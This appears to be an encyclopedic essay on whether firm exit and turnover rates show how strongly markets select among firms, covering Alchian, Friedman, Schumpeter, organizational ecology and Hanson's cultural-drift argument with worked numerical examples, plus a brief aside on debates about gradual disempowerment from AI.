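# Firm Mortality and Turnover as Evidence of How Strongly Markets Select

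## What it means for markets to select among firms

Firm mortality is the rate at which companies disappear, whether through bankruptcy, voluntary closure, delisting from the stock exchange or acquisition. Firm turnover is the rate at which other companies replace them. Statistical offices and financial databases hold decades of records on both, which are sometimes read as a measure of how strong competition is. The economist Armen Alchian (1950) gave the classic statement of the idea behind this reading in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, which compares the market to natural selection. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, so the survivors come to have whatever traits profit required. A high death rate may therefore suggest strong selection, but confirming it takes more information than a count of deaths provides.

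### Firms, establishments, entry and exit

An establishment is a single place of business, such as a plant or a shop. A firm is the whole enterprise and may own one establishment or thousands; the U.S. Census Bureau assigns to a firm every establishment under its operational control. If a chain shuts one of its shops, the closure counts in the statistics as an establishment exit but not a firm exit. If a rival buys the chain and keeps every shop open, the chain disappears as a separate firm even though no shop has closed.

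An entrant is a firm new to a market, and an incumbent is a firm already in it. *BDS Methodology*, the U.S. Census Bureau's guide to its Business Dynamics Statistics, defines entry and exit by establishment. An establishment enters when it has employees in March after having none the March before, and exits when the reverse happens. Temporary shutdowns do not count. A firm is new only if all its establishments are new that year, so a company assembled from existing plants is not counted as new.

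Researchers who study stock markets date the births and deaths of companies differently. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, dated a company's birth from its first report of sales in a financial database, which may come long after its founding, and its death from the year the reports stop. A company that exits in this sense has not necessarily failed. In their data, far more companies exited through mergers and acquisitions than through bankruptcy.

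Two measures describe how fast a group of firms disappears. The hazard rate is the chance that a surviving firm exits in the next year. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a cohort, the firms born in the same period, to exit. If the hazard rate stays at 10% a year, a cohort of 1,000 firms falls to 900 after one year, 810 after two, and half its original size after about 6.6. At 8% the half-life is 8.3 years, and at 12% it is 5.4. A constant hazard rate also means that a firm that has lasted fifty years is as likely to exit next year as one that has lasted five. Daepp and colleagues found a roughly constant hazard rate among listed North American companies, with a half-life of about a decade.

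### Turnover without selection, and selection without turnover

Selection is change in a population that occurs because firms with some trait survive or grow more than firms without it. In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) take their version of this definition from the population geneticist George Price. Their test is to compare the population before and after and see whether the numbers of each kind of firm depend on its properties in a way that chance would not produce. Selection need not bring improvement, and they point out that it would occur even if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms.

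Turnover, by contrast, is only a count of replacements. A made-up industry shows how much turnover and selection can differ. Half of its firms are type A and half are type B. The types could differ in anything that stays fixed over a firm's life, such as family ownership or a policy of never borrowing. Each year new firms replace those that exited, so the total number of firms stays the same.

If an industry starts out evenly split between types A and B, and both types exit at 10% a year, only about 4% of the original firms remain after thirty years. Type A still makes up half the industry, allowing for chance, so almost complete turnover has not changed the mix.

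Now suppose A exits at 8% and B at 12%, and entrants copy the survivors, so new firms divide between the types in the same proportion as they do. The industry still loses 10% of its firms in the first year, so the exit count alone would not reveal the difference. But each year the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 0.92/0.88, or about 1.045. A makes up about 61% of the industry after 10 years and 79% after 30.

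Suppose the exit rates stay the same, but half the entrants are A and half are B, whatever the existing mix, perhaps because founders cannot see what the survivors did right. A's share then rises slowly towards 60% and never passes it. At 60%, out of every hundred firms, A loses 4.8 a year (8% of 60) and B also loses 4.8 (12% of 40). The 9.6 entrants split evenly, so they replace exactly the firms each type lost.

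The table adds two cases in which mortality is about twice as high but the gap between the types is still four points.

| Yearly exit rates | Entrants | A's share after 10 years | After 30 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 10% | copy survivors, or half and half | 50% | 50% | 50%, apart from chance |
| A 8%, B 12% | copy survivors | 61% | 79% | approaches 100% |
| A 8%, B 12% | half A, half B | 57% | just under 60% | 60% |
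| A 18%, B 22% | copy survivors | 62% | 82% | approaches 100% |
| A 18%, B 22% | half A, half B | 54% | 55% | 55% |

When entrants copy survivors, doubling the death rate raises A's share after ten years only from 61% to 62%. When entrants ignore the past, doubling the death rate lowers A's share, because newcomers that have not yet been exposed to much competition make up more of the industry at any moment. Widening the gap between the types' death rates has a much larger effect. If A exits at 6% and B at 14%, average mortality starts at the same 10% as in the original case, but with copying entrants A reaches 71% in ten years. Turnover statistics supply only the death rates, while predicting how a population will change also requires knowing how the trait affects survival and how closely new firms resemble old ones.

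Markets can also select among firms without any turnover. Suppose no firm enters or exits, the two types start with equal output, and A firms grow about 4.5% a year faster than B firms. After ten years, A's share of output is again 61%. Measuring selection only through firm exits would miss this shift.

Selection also has to be kept apart from adaptation, which is change within a firm that goes on existing. If one in twenty B firms converted to type A every year, and exits were the same for both types, A would have 70% of the industry after ten years with no selection at all. Price's equation, which Hodgson and Knudsen set out in an appendix, separates the two:

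$$\bar{e}\,\Delta X = \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, x_i) + \mathrm{E}(e_i\,\Delta x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a firm's trait, $e_i$ is its fitness (how much of it, or of its copies, there is next year), $\bar{e}$ is the average fitness, and $\Delta X$ is the change in the population's average trait. The covariance term is selection, which is nonzero only if the trait and fitness are correlated. The other term is change within firms. In the industry with exit rates of 8% and 12%, if A scores 1, B scores 0, and fitness is the chance of survival, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.88), or 0.01. Dividing by the average survival rate of 0.90 shows that A's share rises by 1.1 percentage points in the first year. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variety in the population. It shrinks as B becomes rare, so A's share grows more slowly even though its survival advantage is unchanged.

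That affects how quickly selection works, and even with faithful copying, A would need about 66 years to reach 95%. Founding and failure take time, as the journal introduction *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) stresses, so an industry observed at one moment may be far from where selection would eventually take it.

### Luck and misleading correlations

Drift is a change in how common a trait is in a population that comes from chance and not from any advantage of the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large draw will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may have a very different mix, even though colour played no part in the drawing.

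The same holds for small industries. Take 100 firms, half of each type, each with a 10% chance of exit in a year. Chance alone will typically shift A's share by about 1.7 percentage points, up or down. That is more than the 1.1 points that a four-point advantage in survival would add. With 10,000 firms, chance would typically move the share by about 0.17 points, and the advantage would be clear. It is therefore hard to tell selection from drift by studying a dozen carmakers over a few years.

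Luck can also keep firms alive for a very long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. On average, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. The game involves no skill, yet the longer a pair had lasted, the less likely it would be to stop soon. Among firms, this pattern would look very much like the reward of experience. Alchian concludes that a company's survival for a century supports no inference until one knows how many companies started with it and what risks they took.

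A trait can also be correlated with survival without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two varieties of a plant that grow equally well in any given soil. By accident, more seeds of one variety land on soil full of lead, so that variety leaves fewer offspring. The entry classes this as a type of drift because the cause is the soil, not the plants. For firms, suppose most of a country's family-owned hardware shops happen to be in mining towns, and the mines close. The family shops will fail at a higher rate than the chains, and a regression that leaves out location will make family ownership look like the cause. Hodgson and Knudsen use the word "sorting" for the observation that some kinds survive more than others, while calling it selection adds a claim about causes.

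### How firms pass on their traits

Inheritance is the passing of a firm's traits to later firms. It explains the difference between 79% and just under 60% in the example, because selection was equally strong in both cases, with A's survival advantage at four percentage points a year. For this reason, many biologists separate selection from the response to selection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The response depends on heritability, which measures how closely offspring follow their parents' departures from the average, from 0 (no correspondence) to 1 (perfect correspondence). Heritability is 1 when entrants copy survivors and 0 when they split evenly. If half the entrants copied survivors and the rest split evenly, A would level off at about 69%.

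Firms have no genes, so their traits must be passed on in some other way. Alchian proposed that businesses copy what successful rivals have in common, and that their mistakes in copying sometimes turn out to be innovations. Hodgson and Knudsen point to routines, the settled ways an organization does things. A chain that opens each outlet from one template, for example, is copying its routines. Hodgson and Knudsen count something as a copy only if the original helped cause it, it resembles the original, and the information behind the resemblance came from the original. Two bakeries that install the same oven because a regulation requires it have therefore not inherited anything from each other.

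Without copying, selection also eventually stops, because bankruptcy by itself only removes firms and each round of removal leaves less variety for the next. Hodgson and Knudsen call this subset selection. They use "generative selection" for a process that includes imperfect copying, which keeps producing new variants and so allows selection to continue indefinitely.

People disagree about how faithfully traits are copied among real firms. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that the copying is poor, because much of a corporation's character comes from its leading officers, and chief executives cannot divide in two. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of any earlier selection have been lost. His argument is about firms and their spin-offs, though, and imitation between unrelated firms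 may transmit more.

### Why it matters for AI, and where the views part

Part of the recent interest in these questions comes from AI. If developers achieved intent alignment, so that every AI system tried to do what the person or organization it acts for wants, the systems' owners would still compete, and competition might favour some owners over others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects those who cede more control to AIs to win out over those who cede less. An Alignment Forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that it is hard to see how the people who lead states and the top AI companies could lose their power without misalignment. They disagree partly about how strongly competition selects among organizations, and firms are the best-recorded case of such selection.

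There are three views of that record. The first, which comes from Alchian and which the economist Milton Friedman put more strongly, is that competition removes unfit firms quickly enough to shape how the survivors behave. The sociologists Hannan and Freeman argue in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* that inertia keeps most firms from changing much, so populations change as new firms replace old ones. The third view, which Yudkowsky's essay shares, is that selection among firms is shallow and need not favour profit.

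The disagreements are largely about facts. Researchers disagree about how often firms exit and why, whether large companies now lose their places faster, and whether survival is associated with productivity, price or demand. They also disagree about how much growth comes from replacing firms and how much from firms improving, and about how long abnormal profits last. Some firms seem to escape selection altogether, because a government or a bank covers their losses or because their owners want something other than profit.

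## The view that competition removes unfit firms quickly

Economic models usually assume that firms maximize profit, although few managers make decisions the way the models describe. Alchian argued that the problem is more basic, because when nobody can foresee results, a manager cannot decide what to do just by aiming to maximize profit. If one project has a higher average return than another but a wider spread of possible outcomes, neither is "the maximum".

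His solution was to look at results and ignore intentions, since a profitable firm survives whatever reasoning led to its profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict where people will still be travelling after the others run out of fuel. If the stations move to another road, the traffic shifts too, even though no traveller has changed route.

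By the same reasoning, economists can predict changes in industries whose managers calculate nothing. Alchian's example was a rise in wages after which every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that wages rise by 10% and make up 70% of one firm's costs but 40% of another's. Costs then rise by 7% at the first firm and 4% at the second. More firms of the first kind will fail, so the surviving firms will use less labour per unit of capital on average, as they would have if every manager had worked out the best response.

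Alchian made only modest claims about the firms that survive. A firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, which he compared to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. Selection can also act only on methods that some firm has tried. And the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful, so selection may favour a taste for risk.

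### From positive profits to maximum profits

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made the stronger claim that firms behave, in a wide range of circumstances, as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. His best-known comparison is to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the geometry of the table, because only a player whose shots come close to what the geometry requires would be an expert. Friedman therefore thought that asking businessmen how they set prices was a poor test of the theory, about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

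He argues that selection works through the growth of firms as well as their deaths. A firm may act from habit or at random. If its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, it prospers and acquires the resources to expand. If not, it tends to lose resources and can continue only if someone adds more from outside. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn, one at a return of 12% a year and the other at 8%. The first will hold 59% of their combined capital after ten years and 75% after thirty.

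The example depends on reinvestment. If the first firm paid half its earnings to its owners, it would grow at 6%, more slowly than its less profitable rival. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) surveys formal literature that includes other conditions under which the argument fails. Friedman relied more on the theory's record of prediction than on natural selection, and he did not expect one model of competition to fit every case. He thought that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors would correctly predict the effect of a tax on retail prices, but would have given the wrong answer about wartime price controls, under which the companies raised output despite higher costs.

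People who cite Alchian and Friedman together tend to overlook that Alchian's standard for survival is positive profits, while Friedman's is maximum profits. Alchian granted that the two standards might coincide under perfect competition, where rivals push prices down until only the best methods cover their costs, but he called that assumption very implausible. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, nonetheless summarizes him as holding that only profit-maximizers survive in the long run. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the origins of Alchian's paper, describes how evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization have both claimed it. The difference between the standards matters for the evidence because a badly run firm with a small profit is a counterexample to Friedman's claim but consistent with Alchian's.

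### Competition from new products and methods

A firm might survive ordinary price competition for a long time by charging or earning a little less. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought such competition relatively unimportant. In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, Schumpeter (1950) argued that the competition that counts comes from new goods, new technologies, new sources of supply and new forms of organization, which strikes at existing firms' "foundations and their very lives". He compared this kind of competition to a bombardment, and price competition to forcing a door. He called growth in which new products or firms displace old ones creative destruction.

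His example is a neighbourhood with several small shops that avoid undercutting one another. If more similar shops open, each has fewer customers, and the owners may respond by raising prices together. The competition that matters to them comes from department stores, chain stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets, which will eventually destroy the arrangement. An economist who looked only at the small shops would miss this and conclude that competition had failed.

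Schumpeter added that such competition works even as a threat. A businessman alone in his field may still feel that he has competitors, and in many cases he will eventually behave much as if he did. This strengthens the view but makes it harder to check against records of exit, since an industry could have few deaths because competition is weak or because every firm has taken the threat seriously.

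Schumpeter gives less support to the claims that competition works quickly and that the firms it removes are unfit. He wanted people to judge the process over "decades or centuries", which is too slow for anyone hoping that markets will correct a bad practice within a manager's career. He also thought that a crisis could kill many firms that would have become vigorous and useful had they survived it. He therefore defended some cartels and price agreements as protection, likening them to the brakes that let a car travel faster. If he was right, some of the firms recorded as dying were unfit only for a particular bad year.

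### Routines as what firms inherit

Alchian had matched imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation, but he left the formal model to others. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built one in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, routines are what persist in a firm, and they include its production methods and its habits of pricing, hiring, ordering stock and deciding how much to spend on research. A firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory. When profits fall short, it searches for better routines by trying methods close to its own or copying a rival.

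In this scheme, selection occurs as profitable firms use their profits to expand, so their routines come to govern a larger share of the industry. Other firms also use profits to judge what is worth copying. Copying is adaptation when an existing firm does it and inheritance when a new firm does. An industry could therefore converge on a good routine with hardly any bankruptcies, if rivals noticed the routine early and could tell what made it work.

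Nelson and Winter simulated an economy of such firms and compared it with American data for 1909 to 1949, which the economist Robert Solow had earlier analysed with a standard growth model. The simulated paths of output, wages and capital per worker broadly resembled the real ones, although none of the simulated firms maximized anything. This supports Alchian's claim that an orderly economy does not need rational firms. But it also means that we cannot tell from national totals whether firms maximize, because both accounts fit the data.

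The two still criticized Friedman's shortcut, partly because the market tests a firm's rules only in the conditions that happen to arise. A firm with a disastrous policy for recessions can flourish as long as there is no recession. More than thirty years later, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter judged that their programme had influenced strategic management, technology studies and organization theory more than economics.

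### Hanson's argument from company deaths

In *Romantic Decay as Cultural Drift* (2025), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that most firms die within about five years and that the biggest last only about twenty on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He thinks they die mainly because their cultures, meaning "the way we do things around here", go bad. He attributes about 90% of the largest firms' stock value to culture, because their tangible assets account for only about 10%.

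Chief executives know about the problem and have both the power and the incentive to fix it. Yet their efforts to change culture take about five years and, by Hanson's figures, fail about two-thirds of the time. If leaders cannot repair cultures from inside, something else must be keeping the average firm from getting steadily worse. Hanson attributes this to bad firms dying and new firms copying the better cultures. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, another of his posts, emphasizes the frequent arrival of new firms with good cultures.

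His main concern is the culture of the whole world. He argues in *We Need Elites To Value Adaption* that centuries ago the world changed slowly and had many cultures, which resisted change and faced strong selection. He thinks all four conditions have since worsened, with a single dominant culture replacing most of the variety. Firms escape the consequences of decay because they are numerous and replaceable. In *Why Not Firm Youth Movements?* he suggests that this is one reason young employees seldom organize to reform a company from below, since they can move to another firm or wait for a new one. People who are unhappy with the world culture can't wait for a rival in the same way, because there is only one.

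Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean any change caused by forces unrelated to what helps a culture survive. The term includes deliberate campaigns, so it is broader than drift in the statistical sense, which is change by chance. In the terms of Price's equation, he believes that change within firms is negative on average and that selection makes up the loss.

Whether selection can do so depends on the relative size of the two effects. In the earlier industry, type A firms exit at 8% a year, type B firms at 12%, and entrants copy survivors. Suppose A firms have a good culture and B firms a bad one, and that some A firms decay into B firms every year while no B firms recover.

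| A firms that decay each year | A's long-run share, exit rates 8% and 12% | A's long-run share, exit rates 6% and 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 88% |
| 2% | 54% | 77% |
| 4% | 8% | 53% |
| 5% | 0% | 41% |

If the industry begins evenly split between good and bad cultures, average mortality starts at 10% in both columns, but the mortality gap between the two cultures is twice as large in the second. At 4% decay, good cultures are rare with the narrower gap and a small majority with the wider one. Without selection, any steady decay would eventually eliminate them. Hanson's contrast between firms and a world culture is therefore logically sound, but short corporate lives are not enough to establish it. Firms with bad cultures must also die at a clearly higher rate than the rest.

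A commenter on *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* proposed regression to the mean as another explanation for the twenty-year figure. Companies get onto a list of the largest partly through luck, and their later results will usually be less extreme because that luck need not continue. If the results of 5,000 equally well-run companies depended only on chance, and each decade's results were independent of the last, only about 50 of the top 500 in one decade would make the list again in the next, even if no company's culture changed. A real list would turn over more slowly because companies keep much of the size they gained through luck.

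This is a serious objection, because exits caused by luck do not filter cultures at all. We cannot separate the two explanations by how long companies stay on an index, but we might by how they perform afterwards. Companies that rose through luck should settle back to about the average for similar firms, while those whose cultures decayed should go on to do worse than average. Measuring culture before the decline would also help, since almost any failure can look cultural in hindsight. Hanson's 90% figure has a similar weakness, because a company's value beyond its tangible assets includes patents, brands and market power.

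The reply does not apply to his other figure, since new firms have not been through any contest that would make them unusually lucky. But early closures still fit his explanation poorly, because a restaurant that closes in its second year has had little time for a good culture to go bad. It may never have found enough customers.

### What should follow if the view is right

If competition removes unfit firms quickly, the firms that exit should be measurably worse than those that stay, and they should exit soon after they fall behind. A small difference that takes half a century to matter would not support this view. Alchian did not say how fast selection works, so a finding that it is slow would be a bigger problem for people who use his argument to explain how firms behave this year than for Alchian himself.

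Unusually high profits should also fade, because they attract imitators, as Nelson and Winter described, and encourage others to make the product obsolete. Schumpeter expected some very large profits, which he thought drew capital into untried ventures, but he did not expect restrictive practices to protect them for long. If the same companies earned far more than their rivals for several decades, even as technology and management changed, that would count against the view, unless those companies had stayed ahead by innovating.

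The most demanding prediction is that competition will drive out owners who want something besides profit, such as prestige, a family name on the door or jobs for a home town, or force them to behave like everyone else. If a well-run firm earns 10% on its capital and its lenders and investors require 7%, the owner can give up three percentage points a year for other purposes and still satisfy them. As competition pushes the 10% towards 7%, that margin shrinks towards zero. But an owner with no outside investors can accept 3% indefinitely without making a loss. That owner meets Alchian's test of positive profits but not Friedman's test of maximum profits, and on Friedman's account should lose market share to rivals who reinvest more.

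## The view that firms rarely change and populations change by replacement

Most theories of organization in the 1970s assumed that leaders watch for changes in their surroundings and adapt their organizations to them. The sociologist Michael Hannan doubted this and asked why organizations failed so often if they could change so easily (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2002). The question led to his 1977 paper with John Freeman, which launched organizational ecology, the study of organizations using biologists' models of populations.

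Hannan and Freeman pointed to several obstacles to change. A firm has sunk money into plant and trained staff that it cannot easily put to other uses. Its managers see only part of what goes on below them, and departments that would lose from a reorganization fight it. Outside the firm, laws restrict who may enter or leave a market, and customers may stop trusting an organization that abandons what it was known for. Hannan and Freeman accepted that leaders plan and that some plans work, but they thought the obstacles were strong enough that births and deaths, more than reorganizations, would explain which kinds of organization become common.

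They therefore studied populations, meaning all the organizations of one kind in one place, such as British carmakers. According to Haveman and David's *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (2008), the field's founding question was why there are so many kinds of organizations. Nobody can answer that by following a single firm, because a high street can go from independent cafés to chains without any café owner joining a chain.

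If firms keep their form for life, the rate of replacement limits how fast a population can change. Suppose a better form of organization appears, and every entrant adopts it but no incumbent does. The new form will account for half of all firms once half the incumbents have been replaced, which takes 6.6 years if 10% of firms exit each year and 13.5 years if 5% do. On Alchian's account, this could happen much sooner because incumbents would copy the new form too.

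Turnover matters more here than in the made-up industry of types A and B because these entrants differ from the firms they replace. But if the old and new forms exit at the same rate, the change comes entirely from founders' choices, not selection.

### How selection could produce inertia

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman mostly treated resistance to change as a fact about organizations. In 1984, in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, they argued that selection produces this resistance. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the argument in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* and then tested it.

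The argument starts from the premise that customers, investors and employees want an organization to be reliable, which means delivering what it promised at the promised time and quality. They may value this more than efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey's example is the Eastern Airlines shuttle, which guaranteed every passenger a seat and kept spare aircraft to honour the guarantee. In June 1961 Eastern flew an extra plane for one passenger, and the publicity more than made up for the loss on the flight.

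People also want accountability, so an organization must be able to document how it used its resources and which rules it followed. Accountability matters most where the risks are high. For example, patients who cannot judge a treatment can still ask whether a licensed doctor followed an accepted procedure.

An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure stays much the same from day to day. Hannan and Freeman called such a structure reproducible. Organizations achieve this by writing down goals and standardizing routines. The same rules and routines make change difficult, because people have learned them and hold positions that depend on them. So if markets remove unreliable firms, the survivors will tend to be firms that resist change, even if nobody wanted them to be rigid.

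If the type A firms in the earlier industry have settled routines and the type B firms improvise, A's rise to 61% in ten years makes the industry more rigid, although no firm has changed. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved more generally that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. Their theorem depends on its assumptions, so data are needed to determine whether improvising puts firms at a disadvantage in real markets.

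Hannan and Freeman defined a structure as having high inertia if the organization rebuilds it much more slowly than its surroundings change. They did not claim that organizations never change. For example, a retailer that needs five years to reorganize has high inertia if its customers' habits change every two years, but low inertia if those habits change every thirty.

The claim also applies mainly to what they called core features. These are an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and broad marketing strategy, including the kind of customer it serves. A firm can change peripheral features, such as joint ventures or directors who also sit on other boards, with less risk.

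Attempts to change a core feature should raise an organization's risk of death, because they disrupt the reliability that kept it alive. Staff must learn new routines, and relationships that rested on trust take time to rebuild. In effect, an old firm that reorganizes faces a new firm's risks again. The danger should be greater in complicated organizations, where a change in one department forces changes in others and prolongs the disruption.

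Ecology differs most clearly from Nelson and Winter's theory on this point. Nelson and Winter's firms search for better routines when profits fall, but in Hannan and Freeman's theory, that search may cause the firm to fail. Their theory also differs on which traits markets select for, predicting that the survivors will be dependable, which may or may not make them efficient.

### Young firms and old firms

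The idea that new organizations run special risks predates organizational ecology. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that an organization is most likely to die just after its founding, and that the risk falls as it ages. Later writers called this the liability of newness. Nonprofit Quarterly repeats his reasons as advice to founders of charities. Members of a new organization have to learn new roles, often with no predecessor to teach them, and working these out takes time and causes conflict. They may be strangers who do not yet trust one another. The organization also lacks the settled ties to customers and suppliers that older rivals have.

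Many early studies agreed with Stinchcombe, but some later ones did not. Yang and Aldrich (2017) describe research in which the failure rate rose during the early months and then fell. Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler found this pattern among West German businesses in 1990 and called it a liability of adolescence. The usual explanation is that a firm starts with money and goodwill, which keep it going for a while even if it is doing badly. Its founders also need time to learn that the business will not work.

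European carmakers show a similar pattern. *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning* (Dobrev, Kim and Hannan, 2001) covers the French, German and British industries from 1885 to 1981. Half of all carmakers were gone within 1.8 years in Britain and Germany and within 2.6 years in France. In Britain and Germany, the chance of closing or leaving the industry peaked in a firm's second six months, when it was more than 40% higher than in the first six. In the second and third years it was about half the peak level.

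However, the hump may not be an effect of age. It disappeared in France and Britain once the researchers accounted for firms that had changed their position in the market. Its exact shape also depends on the conventions used to date entry and exit, since the sources gave only the year for most firms.

Two other liabilities concern old firms. The liability of senescence comes from inside the firm, which accumulates rules and stale relationships as it ages and becomes less agile. The liability of obsolescence comes from outside, when the market that a firm has become very good at serving changes. Only senescence would make a firm deteriorate in a market that stayed the same.

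Wagner and his co-authors found that West German establishments between 1975 and 2006 were most likely to exit in their first five years and least likely at ages 15 to 18, after which the risk rose again. That rise could reflect either liability of old age, senescence or obsolescence. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, tried to separate the two by distinguishing the age of a commune from the age of the design it followed, and found strong support for senescence and weaker support for obsolescence. Communes are very different from firms, though, and were less exposed to changes in technology and demand.

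### When the average risk falls but no firm becomes safer

All of these explanations assume that something happens to a firm as it gets older. But a cohort's hazard rate can also fall with age even if each firm's own risk stays constant. Suppose that 500 new firms are strong, with a constant 5% chance of exit each year, and another 500 are weak, with a constant 25% chance.

| Age of cohort | Firms left | Share that are weak | Exit rate in the next year |
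|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1,000 | 50% | 15.0% |
| 5 years | 506 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 10 years | 328 | 9% | 6.7% |
| 20 years | 181 | 1% | 5.2% |

A researcher who could not tell strong firms from weak ones would see the risk fall by almost two-thirds and might conclude that firms learn from experience. In fact the weak ones have simply gone. If time runs continuously, the average hazard $\bar{h}$ falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the surviving firms:

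$$\frac{d\bar{h}}{dt} = -\mathrm{Var}(h)$$

This is Price's covariance term again, with a firm's risk of death as the trait. The more firms differ in that risk, the faster the average risk falls, and it stops falling once only one type of firm is left.

A falling hazard is evidence of adaptation if Stinchcombe was right that each firm gets better at what it does, but evidence of selection if firms differed from the start and the market removed the weaker ones. Some researchers whom Daepp and colleagues cite interpret the liability of newness as selection. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the curve for a whole cohort. They need to measure what makes firms strong, such as their starting capital or the founder's experience, and see whether the risk still falls with age among firms that are alike in those respects.

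The loss of weak firms can also hide ageing. If each firm's risk of dying rises slowly as it gets older, the two effects may cancel out and leave the nearly constant hazard that researchers find among listed companies.

### How crowding affects the death rate

A firm's chances of survival may also depend on how many others of its kind exist. Hannan and his colleagues call that number density, and they expect it to affect mortality in two ways. When a kind of organization is rare, it is unfamiliar, so banks hesitate to lend to it and workers to join it. As the number grows, the form becomes legitimate, meaning that people take it for granted, and each firm's risk of death falls.

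But more firms also means more competition. Ten firms form 45 pairs of possible rivals, and twenty form 190, so rivalry grows roughly with the square of the number. Early on, the gain in legitimacy outweighs the extra competition. Later it does not, because a form that everyone already accepts has little more acceptance to gain. If $N$ is the number of firms, the standard model is:

$$\text{mortality} \propto \exp(aN + bN^2), \qquad a<0,\ b>0$$

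Mortality is lowest where the slope of the exponent, $a + 2bN$, is zero, which is at $N = -a/2b$. If $a$ is −0.02 and $b$ is 0.0001, mortality is lowest at 100 firms. Suppose also that the first firm of its kind would face a 10% chance of exit each year.

| Number of firms | Exponent | Yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 50 | −0.75 | 4.7% |
| 100 | −1.00 | 3.7% |
| 150 | −0.75 | 4.7% |
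| 200 | 0 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.25 | 35% |

Foundings should follow the opposite curve, rising with density at first and then falling. Hannan and Freeman (1987) found such a curve in the founding of American national labour unions between 1836 and 1985.

Dobrev and colleagues modified the model for the carmakers. They assumed that the idea of a car company crosses borders more easily than competition does, so they measured legitimacy by the number of carmakers in all of Europe and competition by the square of the number in each country. For France in the industry's earliest years, they estimated a coefficient of −0.01 for each European carmaker and 0.00022 for the square of the number of French ones. A hundred more firms in Europe would cut a French firm's hazard by about 63%, while 50 French rivals would raise it by about 73%. If France always had 40% of Europe's carmakers, the hazard there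 would be lowest with about 142 in Europe, 57 of them French. These figures are rough because the published −0.01 is rounded to one digit.

The estimates had the expected signs in all three countries, but only the legitimacy effect was statistically significant at the 5% level in France and Britain, and only the competition effect was in Germany. Part of the reason may be that the researchers also included a separate count of rivals that made engines in the same range of sizes, which would capture some of the effect of competition.

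That narrower count mattered in every country. A French firm that made a single size of engine and had 100 rivals in the same range had a hazard 65% higher than a similar firm with no rivals there. In Britain and Germany, the hazard for such a firm was 2.7 times as high. Crowding raised the hazard mainly when a firm had more than 50 such rivals, and in France the effect had disappeared by the time the industry was fifty years old. Some of these firms may have died because of their position in the market, even if they were no less efficient than the survivors.

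The formula multiplies every firm's hazard by the same factor, so crowding also strengthens selection by widening the gap between the exit rates of strong and weak firms. In the industry of types A and B, suppose crowding doubles exit rates from 8% and 12% to 16% and 24%. The gap grows from four points to eight, and if entrants copy survivors, A's share after ten years is 73% instead of 61%. In the earlier table, mortality roughly doubled but the gap stayed the same, and A's share reached only 62%. A high death rate therefore goes with strong selection if its cause multiplies firms' risks, but not necessarily if its cause adds the same amount to each risk. The multiplication is an assumption of the model, and a recession or a war might well work differently.

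### Whether the curve shows legitimacy

Researchers in these studies counted firms, saw mortality fall as the count rose, and attributed the fall to growing legitimacy, which they did not measure. Haveman and David describe the researchers' long dispute over this with the sociologist Lynne Zucker, and later with Joel Baum and Walter Powell, who wanted more direct measures. A growing industry also attracts parts suppliers, repair shops and trained mechanics. These would lower mortality as the number of firms rose, whatever the public thought of the industry.

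The ecologists reply that legitimacy in their sense is hard to observe directly, because people rarely comment on what they take for granted. Few sources record opinion about carmakers consistently from 1885 onwards, whereas counts of firms exist for many industries. They also argue that the theory predicts more than the curve, for example that legitimacy spreads across borders while competition stays mostly national. The European estimates give this some support, although suppliers and mechanics can cross borders too.

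Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Organizational form emergence*, a meta-analysis by Bogaert, Boone and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies and found that the legitimacy effect was positive on average but varied widely between populations. *Analyzing Unexpected Density Dependence Effects on Organizational Births* examines one population that did not fit, New York's life insurers between 1842 and 1904, and identifies six possible reasons for such results. *Better Together*, a meta-analysis by Lander and Heugens (2017), found that density models explain foundings and failures better when researchers add institutional variables. That favours the critics, who never denied that acceptance matters and objected only to inferring it from the number of firms.

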